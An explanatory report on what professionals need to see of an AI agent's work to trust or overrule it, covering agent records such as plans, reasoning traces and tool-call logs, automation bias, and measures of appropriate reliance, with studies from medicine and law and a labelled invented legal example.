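# What Professionals Need to See of an AI Agent's Work to Trust or Overrule It

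## AI agents in professional work and the records they leave

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as search engines, databases, program code or a web browser. A language model generates text that calls for searches and commands, and the software around it carries them out and returns the results. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Companies now offer agents for professional work. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), for example, recommends the company's research agent for "high-stakes, source-heavy work" in consulting, finance and law. The person who delegates a task to an agent has to decide whether to accept or overrule the result. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined the same decision in pilots and plant operators long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for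 it comes from their research.

### Many steps and an absent reader

Earlier medical AI systems mostly mapped an input directly to an output, such as a scan to a probability of disease. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) contrast that design with the systems in 557 studies they reviewed, which variously split a task into parts, call outside tools, keep intermediate results in memory and change course in response to new information. They found that researchers test the accuracy of these systems more consistently than the reliability of the process or the traceability of the evidence.

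*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma who came to the emergency department with palpitations and a pulse of 194. A model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first drug for her heart rhythm. An agent also started with adenosine, but it checked the drug against her history, searched for guidance on its use in asthma, found a warning of severe bronchospasm and switched to verapamil, the reference answer. A doctor can weigh a bare recommendation of verapamil against her own judgement, as she would a colleague's. To assess how the agent reached it, she would also want to know what it searched for, which guideline it used (in this case, one from 2015) and whether it read the text correctly.

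The agent made those choices without asking the doctor. It makes more at every step of a run, such as which search terms and date range to use, which of forty results to open, and when to stop looking. An early mistake can affect everything after it and still leave the final answer fluent and well organised. The person who must judge the answer usually didn't watch the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) describe how software developers routinely delegate a task, step away and return to a message. The 5,851 coding sessions they studied contained 355,942 tool calls, around sixty a session. Some agents now work with even less supervision. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the "dots" it introduced in September 2026 keep working between conversations and bring results back for review.

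### Who writes each record

An agent's run leaves several kinds of record, and their value as evidence depends largely on who or what produced them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and sorts the links in such records by origin. The software that runs the agent records some links as events happen, a person or another model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest. Wang and colleagues rank the declared links as the weakest, because an agent can cite a page that does not support its claim.

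| Record | Who writes it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, before or during the work | The steps it intended | Whether it took them |
| Reasoning trace | The model, often in condensed form | Considerations the model put into words | Whether those considerations produced the answer |
| Action trace | The software supplies steps and screenshots; the agent often adds comments | The order of events, in readable form | Settings that the display leaves out |
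| Tool-call log | The surrounding software | The exact input and result of each call | Why the agent made the call, or what a better one would have returned |
| Agent's summary | The agent, at the end | The agent's own account of what it did and found | Anything the agent left unmentioned |
| Source evidence | Courts, journals, hospital record systems and other outside parties; the agent selects | Whether a passage bears out a claim | Material the agent never retrieved |

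The reasoning trace is the easiest record to misread because it looks like a direct view of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes models that "think" before they answer and again between tool calls. Wang and colleagues treat the resulting text as model output, not as an observation of the computation behind the answer. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a stated explanation matches what produced the answer, and a reader cannot establish it from the trace alone. Often there is also little reasoning text to read. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning from developers and offers a summary instead. Of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, most of them run with Anthropic's Claude Code, 11.5% contained any reasoning text, at a median length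 of 40 characters.

Plans have a different weakness, because an agent may state several. When a session contained both a structured task list and prose plans, the two overlapped little, with an average score of 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose plans later, after reading the code, when they could name the next few steps. Their closing summaries mentioned only about one action in eleven.

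The tool-call log is the one record of the agent's conduct that the agent does not compose. Going by the contents that Wang and colleagues describe, a full entry for one call holds:

- the agent that made the call, with the start and end times;
- the name of the tool;
- the arguments, meaning the exact search terms, filters, file names or commands;
- the permission under which the software allowed the call;
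- the output that came back;
- any error.

A log, even a complete one, can establish that a search came before a conclusion, but not that the conclusion depended on it. Someone would have to test that inference, for instance by running the task again without the search. The published descriptions of the logging systems in the survey also mention no protection against later alteration, so a log deserves about as much trust as whoever keeps it.

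### An invented example: is the claim out of time?

The following case is invented, including the court decisions. A lawyer in Brooklyn asks an agent whether a client can still sue over defective building work that the contractor finished four years ago. New York allows six years for breach of contract and three for negligence, so the answer depends on which period a court would apply to this kind of claim. The state's intermediate appeal court, the Appellate Division, has four departments, and a trial judge in Brooklyn must follow the Second Department's rulings unless the state's highest court has decided the question. The agent searches only decisions from the First Department, which covers Manhattan and the Bronx. It finds three that apply six years and reports that the client has two years left. It misses a Second Department decision that applies three years, under which the claim expired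 a year ago.

The stated plan would reassure the lawyer. The agent was to find the New York appellate decisions, read the leading ones and work out the expiry date, and nothing in that is wrong, because it chose the First Department filter later. The reasoning trace might reveal the mistake if the model wrote that the contractor's office is in Manhattan and the First Department therefore governs. But the model might not have mentioned the choice, and a condensed version of the trace could leave it out. The action trace would have a line such as "Searched New York appellate decisions, 23 results", which doesn't mention the filter. A screenshot beside it might show the ticked First Department box at the edge of the page.

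The tool-call log has the error in plain view:

```
Call 7      research agent, 14:02:11 to 14:02:13
Tool        case search
Arguments   query: defective construction, limitation period
            state: New York
            court: Appellate Division, First Department
            dates: any
Permission  read only
Output      23 decisions (list attached)
Error       none
```

The search ran without a technical error. A lawyer will catch the problem if she reads as far as the name of the court and remembers where she will file. The log contains only what this search returned, so she must still run a better search herself to find the missing decision.

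The source evidence would pass most of the checks she is likely to make. The three decisions exist, the quotations are exact, and each decision applies a six-year period. The only sign of a problem is the court named at the head of each opinion. Wang and colleagues note that different runs can share the same supporting evidence, so the evidence cannot be used to reconstruct the run. An agent that had searched all four departments and ignored the Second Department's ruling could have cited the same three cases. The summary might read "New York appellate courts apply a six-year period, so the claim is timely", which fairly describes the cases the agent found but is wrong for this client. A clause stating that the search covered only the First Department would have alerted her to the problem.

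### Trust, reliance and automation bias

If the lawyer now leaves the file alone for a month, she has relied on the agent, whether or not she trusts it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where an "agent" can be a person or a machine. It treats reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the time available. A lawyer with a filing due at five may rely on a system she distrusts, and one who trusts it may still read every case because her firm requires it. So a study in which people report more trust does not show whether they act differently or better. Acting better means relying on the system appropriately, which is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. Over-reliance is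 accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting right output.

Lee and See identify three kinds of information that can support trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it operates and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use fits their intent. For the Brooklyn lawyer, performance would be how often the agent has answered limitation questions correctly, process would be how it searched this time, and purpose would be whether its maker built it for New York litigation or for general questions. The log of a single run mostly covers process and contains no error rate. Lee and See note, however, that people infer one kind of information from another, and estimate performance from what they understand of the process. A careful-looking trace may therefore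 raise a reader's opinion of the agent's accuracy without containing any evidence of it.

Lee and See wrote about displays that a designer had specified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that language-model agents are different, because the process that produces an agent's behaviour also produces the plan, running commentary and summary that describe it. The Brooklyn agent had not detected that it had searched the wrong department, so its account could not be expected to mention the error.

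People who work with a system that is usually right can fail in two related ways. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is inadequate checking of what the automation does. According to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two errors that automation bias may produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite contrary information from elsewhere. The lawyer who lets the file rest commits both, since she follows the agent's advice and misses the ruling it never flagged. In discussions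 of agents, "omission" can also mean that the agent left something relevant out of its output or report.

Skitka tested both errors on 80 undergraduates who monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events, and the experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave a wrong directive on six occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these; only one student followed none. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. The results show that an aid can raise average performance while making people worse at catching its errors, even with accurate instruments in front of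 them. However, a laboratory task with students is weak evidence of how often a lawyer or a doctor would make these errors.

### What ChatGPT shows its users in late 2026

Users' view of an agent's work depends heavily on which part of a product they are using. Deep research, the agent that OpenAI recommends for law and finance, lets users edit a research plan before it starts. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the finished report includes citations, a list of the sources used and a history of the research activity. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on July 9, 2026 for longer tasks across apps and files, lets users follow its progress, change its direction and approve important actions. Since October 16, GPT-6 Pro has been able to divide a task among several agents working in parallel, and users can open each completed task to see what the agent did.

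An activity history of this kind is an action trace, and it would have helped the Brooklyn lawyer only if it included the search filter. Fuller records may also go to someone other than the person reviewing the work. Since May 22, 2026, OpenAI has given workspace administrators a view of agent activity in their own console, but the administrator is rarely the person deciding whether to accept a piece of legal research. In ordinary chat, GPT-6 can now begin its answer while it is still using tools and add findings as they arrive, so a reader may act on the opening lines before the search is over.

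Yan and colleagues report that newer models hide tool calls and intermediate steps that OpenAI's o3 model displayed. They give this as their reason for studying o3 rather than later models such as GPT-5, but they did not test it. They had to collect o3's answers, in June 2025, through the ChatGPT website because users could see the complete traces only there. Even with o3, then, what users could see depended on the interface as well as the model.

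OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, current in December 2026, explains how to choose a model and how long it should think, but not whether users can see individual tool calls in ordinary chat. The report is too sweeping about newer products in general, because deep research and GPT-6 Pro both let users review an agent's steps. The report could still be right about how much detail users see. A physician checking the verapamil recommendation would need to see the agent's query and the guideline it retrieved, not just a heading that reads "searched medical guidelines."

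## Appropriate reliance and how it is measured

When a professional reviews an agent's result, the result is either right or wrong, and she either accepts or rejects it. Of the four possible outcomes, only accepting a right result and rejecting a wrong one count as appropriate reliance.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
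| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined the rules and guidance on AI in New York's court system and reduced a lawyer's duty of review to two measurable rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI count the tools' errors but do not measure how likely people are to catch them.

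The table simplifies by treating an output as wholly right or wholly wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. The Brooklyn agent quoted three decisions accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from them. A researcher who scored each claim would rate that output mostly right despite the wrong conclusion. The score for the conclusion matters more to a professional who is about to act on it.

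### Trust, satisfaction and agreement

Questionnaires are the easiest way to study reliance, but people's answers match their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less. A disclosure that sends people to the sources might therefore improve their checking but lower the product's trust score.

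*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings did not match their behaviour. In the experiment, 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning audited 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The researchers picked the alerts so that the system was right on 14 and wrong on six. One group saw only the system's verdict, another had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. Average trust was almost identical for the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23), and participants rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher. But when a participant's first judgement was right and the system was wrong, dashboard users kept their own answer 29% of the time on average, and chatbot users only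 11%.

Agreement measures what reviewers do, but it doesn't distinguish accepting correct output from accepting wrong output. Suppose an agent is right in 80 cases out of 100. A perfect reviewer accepts those 80 and rejects the other 20, so she agrees with the agent 80% of the time. A reviewer who accepts 80% of outputs at random has the same agreement rate. Accuracy has a related flaw, because someone who accepts everything from this agent makes the correct decision in 80% of cases without reading any of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that had at least one measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen of them also reported accuracy, and eight reported agreement.

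### Separating acceptance from discrimination

Two proportions describe a reviewer more fully. H is the share of right outputs that she accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. Ideally H would be 1 and F would be 0. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation to the right of the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who accepts 84% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 1. If she accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, her d′ is 0, whether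 that rate is 10% or 90%.

The formula is based on a model in which each output gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is, and she accepts the output if that impression is above her threshold. A lower threshold raises both H and F but does not change d′, though this holds exactly only if the impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal spread. The formula also gives no finite value when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily when an experiment includes only a few wrong outputs.

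A disclosure can lower reviewers' threshold for accepting an agent's answers without improving their discrimination. Suppose reviewers who see only the answers accept 80% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones. When the developer adds a fluent explanation, they accept 91% and 60%. Their d′ is 1.09 both times, so they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the share of correct decisions still rises from 76% to 81% even though more errors get through, because most of the extra answers they accept are right.

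*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, found a similar pattern. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down. Participants followed the advice more often with explanations, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. That difference could easily be chance, although the data do not rule out a modest effect in either direction. The paper cautions against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

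### Starting from the person's own judgement

H and F leave one thing out. A reviewer who accepts a right answer may have believed it already, in which case the agent's disclosures did nothing. To deal with this, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that compare the person's judgement before and after she sees the AI's output. As Raees and Papangelis describe them, both use only the cases in which the person and the AI started out on different sides of the truth:

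- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where her first judgement was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where her first judgement was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she ends with the right answer.

If a radiologist misreads 20 scans that the AI reads correctly, and switches to the AI's reading on 12, her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.6. If she correctly reads 10 scans that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her own reading on 4, her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 0.4. A high RAIR with a low RSR suggests she follows the AI whether or not it is right.

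Explanations can move the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that listed only the features behind a prediction, and lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The direction of each effect is fairly clear, but the ranges are too wide to tell how large either effect is.

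The drone experiment showed the same pattern. RAIR was 0.35 in the group without explanations, 0.50 with the dashboard and 0.48 with the chatbot, while RSR was 0.57, 0.29 and 0.11, respectively. Accuracy rose from 0.62 without explanations to 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chatbot. Accepting every verdict would have given an accuracy of 0.70, about the same as the chatbot group's.

The dashboard result is harder to interpret. If each decision was a plain yes or no to the system's verdict, the published averages imply that H rose from about 0.76 to 0.93 with either interface, while F stayed at about 0.70 with the dashboard and rose to about 0.80 with the chatbot. The dashboard would then have improved discrimination even though RSR fell by half. This is possible because RSR excludes anyone who first agreed with a wrong verdict and then changed their mind after inspecting the evidence.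 These figures are rough, since each group had 19 people and there were six wrong alerts, but they are a good reason to report H and F alongside RAIR and RSR.

RAIR and RSR are also hard to use in practice for agents because they require people to decide before seeing the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. This works for a scan or an alert, but a lawyer who delegates a day of research has usually done none of it herself, so her first judgement would be a hunch. H and F require only her decision and a known right answer, so they suit delegated work better. In the same review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the values they report may not carry over to professionals.

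### When a review improves on the agent

A reviewer with some ability to discriminate can still leave the results worse than she found them, even before anyone counts the cost of her time. Suppose the agent is right with probability p. If nobody reviews its work, the final answer is right with probability p. With a review, there are two ways to end up with a right answer. The agent may be right and the reviewer accept its output, which has probability pH. Or the agent may be wrong, the reviewer may reject the output, and she may then find the right answer herself. If she manages that last step with probability r, this route has probability (1 − p)(1 − F)r. Adding the two and subtracting p gives the gain over the agent alone:

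gain = (1 − p)(1 − F)r − p(1 − H)

The term before the minus sign is the share of cases in which she repairs an error, and the term after it is the share in which she discards a right answer. In 1,000 cases with p = 0.8, F = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the agent gets 200 wrong, and the reviewer rejects 100 of those and repairs 50. If H is 0.95, she also rejects 40 of the 800 right outputs, so the review adds ten correct answers, a gain of 0.01. If H is 0.90, she rejects 80 right outputs, so the review leaves 30 fewer correct answers, a loss of 0.03, even though her d′ is still about 1.3.

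The formula assumes that a wrongly rejected output always ends in an error, which is often too harsh. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may order another test and come back to it. If the reviewer recovered the right answer in half of these cases, the loss of 0.03 would become a gain of 0.01. The formula also counts all errors equally, but a hospital might reasonably keep a review that lowers the total number of correct answers if it removes the fatal errors.

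Review gets harder to justify as agents improve. With F and r at 0.5, a reviewer of an agent that is right 80% of the time breaks even if she wrongly rejects one right output in 16. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the break-even rate falls to one in 76.

Older experiments fit this arithmetic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. These averages describe systems that predate current agents, but cases where the AI is better have since become much more common. The newer review by Raees and Papangelis, which gives no pooled effect, found mixed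 results from attempts to improve appropriate reliance. Seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect.

### Overruling an AI that is usually right

In a recent medical study, an AI outscored the kind of professionals who would likely review its work. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

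The study compared the AI with physicians working alone. Physicians did not review the AI's diagnoses, so the study gives no values for H, F or r. A physician who overrules the AI whenever her own diagnosis differs always ends up with her own answer, so on the emergency cases she would score 47%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

Let q be the probability that the AI's diagnosis is wrong, given everything she has seen. If she accepts the diagnosis, she is right with probability 1 − q. If she rejects it, she is right with probability qr, on the same harsh assumption as before. Rejecting is therefore the better choice only when q is greater than 1/(1 + r). With 0.47 as a stand-in for r, she needs to be at least 68% sure that the AI is wrong before overruling it. The value 0.47 is probably too high, since the cases the AI gets wrong may well be harder than average for physicians too.

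Before she looks at the details, the chance that the AI is wrong is 20%. To raise that to 68%, she needs evidence that is about eight and a half times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Her disagreement with the AI is much weaker evidence than that. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, she will disagree with 53% of its correct diagnoses. Even if she also disagreed with all of its wrong ones, disagreement would be only about twice as likely when the AI is wrong.

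She needs a specific fact that would rarely be there if the answer were right. For example, the AI may have misread a potassium result or assumed that the patient still takes a drug stopped last month. In the Brooklyn case, the court filter in the search log is such a fact. A vague sense that the agent was careless would not be enough. A disclosure is therefore useful to a reviewer facing a strong agent mainly if it exposes such facts when they exist.

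Simulated cases leave out many of those facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft built the hard cases for an earlier round of the research. A language model held the full case file and released a finding only when the physician or the AI asked for it. If someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the model made up a plausible result. The physicians typed their questions into a chat window, so they could learn nothing about the patient that the AI could not. At a bedside, a physician can see that the patient is struggling to breathe or hear from a daughter that the pills ran out, and either might be a good reason to overrule a diagnosis.

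The 21 physicians in that earlier round were all generalists, who in practice might have referred such cases to specialists. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to ordinary practice. However, EconoTimes notes that the simulations did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes, and that they again did not include specialist teams.

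The AI's advantage probably isn't just a product of simulation. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a separate study in *Science* in April 2026 that tested an OpenAI reasoning model in experiments that included actual emergency department cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To estimate H and F, the researchers would also have to show physicians the system's diagnoses and record which ones the physicians accept.

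## Automation bias among clinicians, lawyers and analysts

A hospital or law firm that wants its staff to review an agent's work needs a rough estimate of F, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept when they have no special help in checking. Medical researchers have tried to measure F by planting errors in AI advice and recording how doctors responded. The best-known evidence about lawyers is a list of court decisions on AI-invented citations, which is a much poorer guide to F than its length suggests.

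### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the supposed AI credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

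| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a suggestion was right, rating the image correctly meant accepting it, so the middle column is H. The last column gives only an upper limit on F, because a radiologist who got one of the 12 images wrong may have copied the suggestion or made a different mistake. That limit is 0.80 for the inexperienced group and 0.55 for the very experienced one. Putting these values into the formula for d′ gives the very experienced radiologists a discrimination of at least about 0.8, while the inexperienced ones may have had none. The very experienced radiologists also accepted slightly more of the right suggestions, so they were not simply warier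 of the AI.

The radiologists never rated the 12 images unaided, so the experiment cannot separate the harm that wrong suggestions did from the help that right ones gave. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. These two features may well have opposite effects, since doctors may check suggestions more carefully when a real patient's care is at stake but may stop checking when the system is nearly always right. Medical Economics describes a study in which physicians missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, although 75% of the 20 participants believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspected that the physicians had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

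A 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews includes the missing baseline. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations, once with AI prompts and once without. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is a large omission error, in Skitka's sense, among trained professionals, but ten readers and a test set enriched with AI errors are not enough to estimate its size in ordinary screening.

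*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings in patient care. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the machine's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. This F of 0.25 is much lower than the mammography figures, perhaps partly because the clinicians had the tracing and the patient in front of them.

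Radiologists who follow an AI's mistakes can still do better with it than without it. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, and the reading workload fell by 44%. But using AI may weaken the skill reviewers need to catch its remaining errors. After four Polish centres introduced AI into colonoscopy, experienced endoscopists working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study compared the three months before with the three months after and was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

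### The 2025 trial with AI-trained physicians

A language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose rather than as a single point on a scale, such as a BI-RADS category. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested language model advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan between June 20 and August 15, 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

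Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference material and could also consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

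Physicians who received unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received a set containing errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

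These averages probably understate the effect of a planted error on someone who reads it. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. If the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses came from the three cases with errors, the errors made physicians miss the correct diagnosis in about 29% of those cases, or about 41% if they affected only the 70% who looked. These rough estimates fall between the result of the electrocardiogram study and the worst of the mammography results.

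Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but it does not show whether the training reduced it. The same team later tried a behavioural nudge as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Bad advice from a machine, or from anyone

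Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of inaccurate information in general, not of automation specifically. On their reading, a wrong lead from ChatGPT makes a physician do worse for the same reason as one from a colleague or an out-of-date textbook. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, a larger gap in scores between the groups counts as stronger automation bias. But inaccurate information from any source would also produce a gap, so its size can't show which explanation is right.

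The missing control condition is the same wrong advice from a human source. A trial could give physicians identical texts, some right and some wrong, and attribute them to ChatGPT for one half and to an experienced colleague for the other. The part of the harm that belongs to the machine would then be

(A_right − A_wrong) − (C_right − C_wrong)

where A is the physicians' accuracy with advice attributed to the AI and C is their accuracy with advice attributed to the colleague. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 points under both labels, the result is zero and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If it lowers accuracy by 15 points under the AI's name and by 5 under the colleague's, ten points are due to the machine. A further group with no advice at all would show how much of each drop is real harm and how much is the loss of good advice.

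In an earlier experiment with a similar design, researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice impaired physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This supports the reply but isn't conclusive, because changing the label doesn't test the effects of a real system's other distinctive features, such as its speed, its fluency and the hundreds of correct answers it may have given the same doctor that month.

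The experiment also doesn't test whether the AI's advice made physicians search less for evidence themselves. To test that, researchers would have to record what physicians looked up. If physicians given AI advice opened fewer references than physicians given the same advice from a colleague, the AI would have reduced their checking, even if both groups were equally wrong.

The remedy may depend on why physicians accept a wrong diagnosis from AI. A reminder that AI makes mistakes is meant to correct misplaced faith in machines. But if physicians follow plausible wrong advice from any source, that reminder probably won't do much, and they need something that exposes the particular error.

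### Physicians who gained little from a better model

Physicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine to work through written cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), which is compatible with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 working alone had a median of 92%, and its estimated advantage over the physicians with only conventional resources was 16 points (confidence interval 2 to 30).

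A physician who had submitted GPT-4's answers unchanged would have outperformed most of her colleagues. Some of the physicians may never have got the right output from the model, so this result doesn't necessarily show under-reliance. Goh and colleagues suggested several explanations, including ineffective prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions, but did not test any of them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues also raised poor prompting as a possible cause. In their own trial, with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis combining the two assessments.

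In another trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US-licensed physicians a video of an actor with chest pain and asked them about triage, risk and treatment. The physicians then saw advice from GPT-4, which they had not prompted themselves, and could change their answers. They changed some and became more accurate. Physicians are evidently willing to take good advice when they don't have to prompt for it, which makes it more likely that poor prompting explains part of the earlier null result. Since an agent collects its own information and delivers a finished answer, its users may be less prone to errors from poor prompting and more prone to the kind that Qazi and colleagues found.

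Professionals can also show algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that roughly 75% of studies found this aversion and that it was strongest among experts. The finding about experts is hard to reconcile with the mammography experiment, in which experts accepted at least as many correct suggestions as novices did. Given the AI's wide lead in Microsoft's 2026 study, a physician who habitually prefers her own answer now gives up far more than she would have with GPT-4 in 2024.

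Most of these results come from written cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes the same limitation in randomised research on language models in diagnosis generally. One study of actual care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found little sign that physicians copy AI. A classifier could hardly distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would look equally similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly told them what they would have written anyway. F can't be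 calculated from this comparison without known errors in the chatbot's output.

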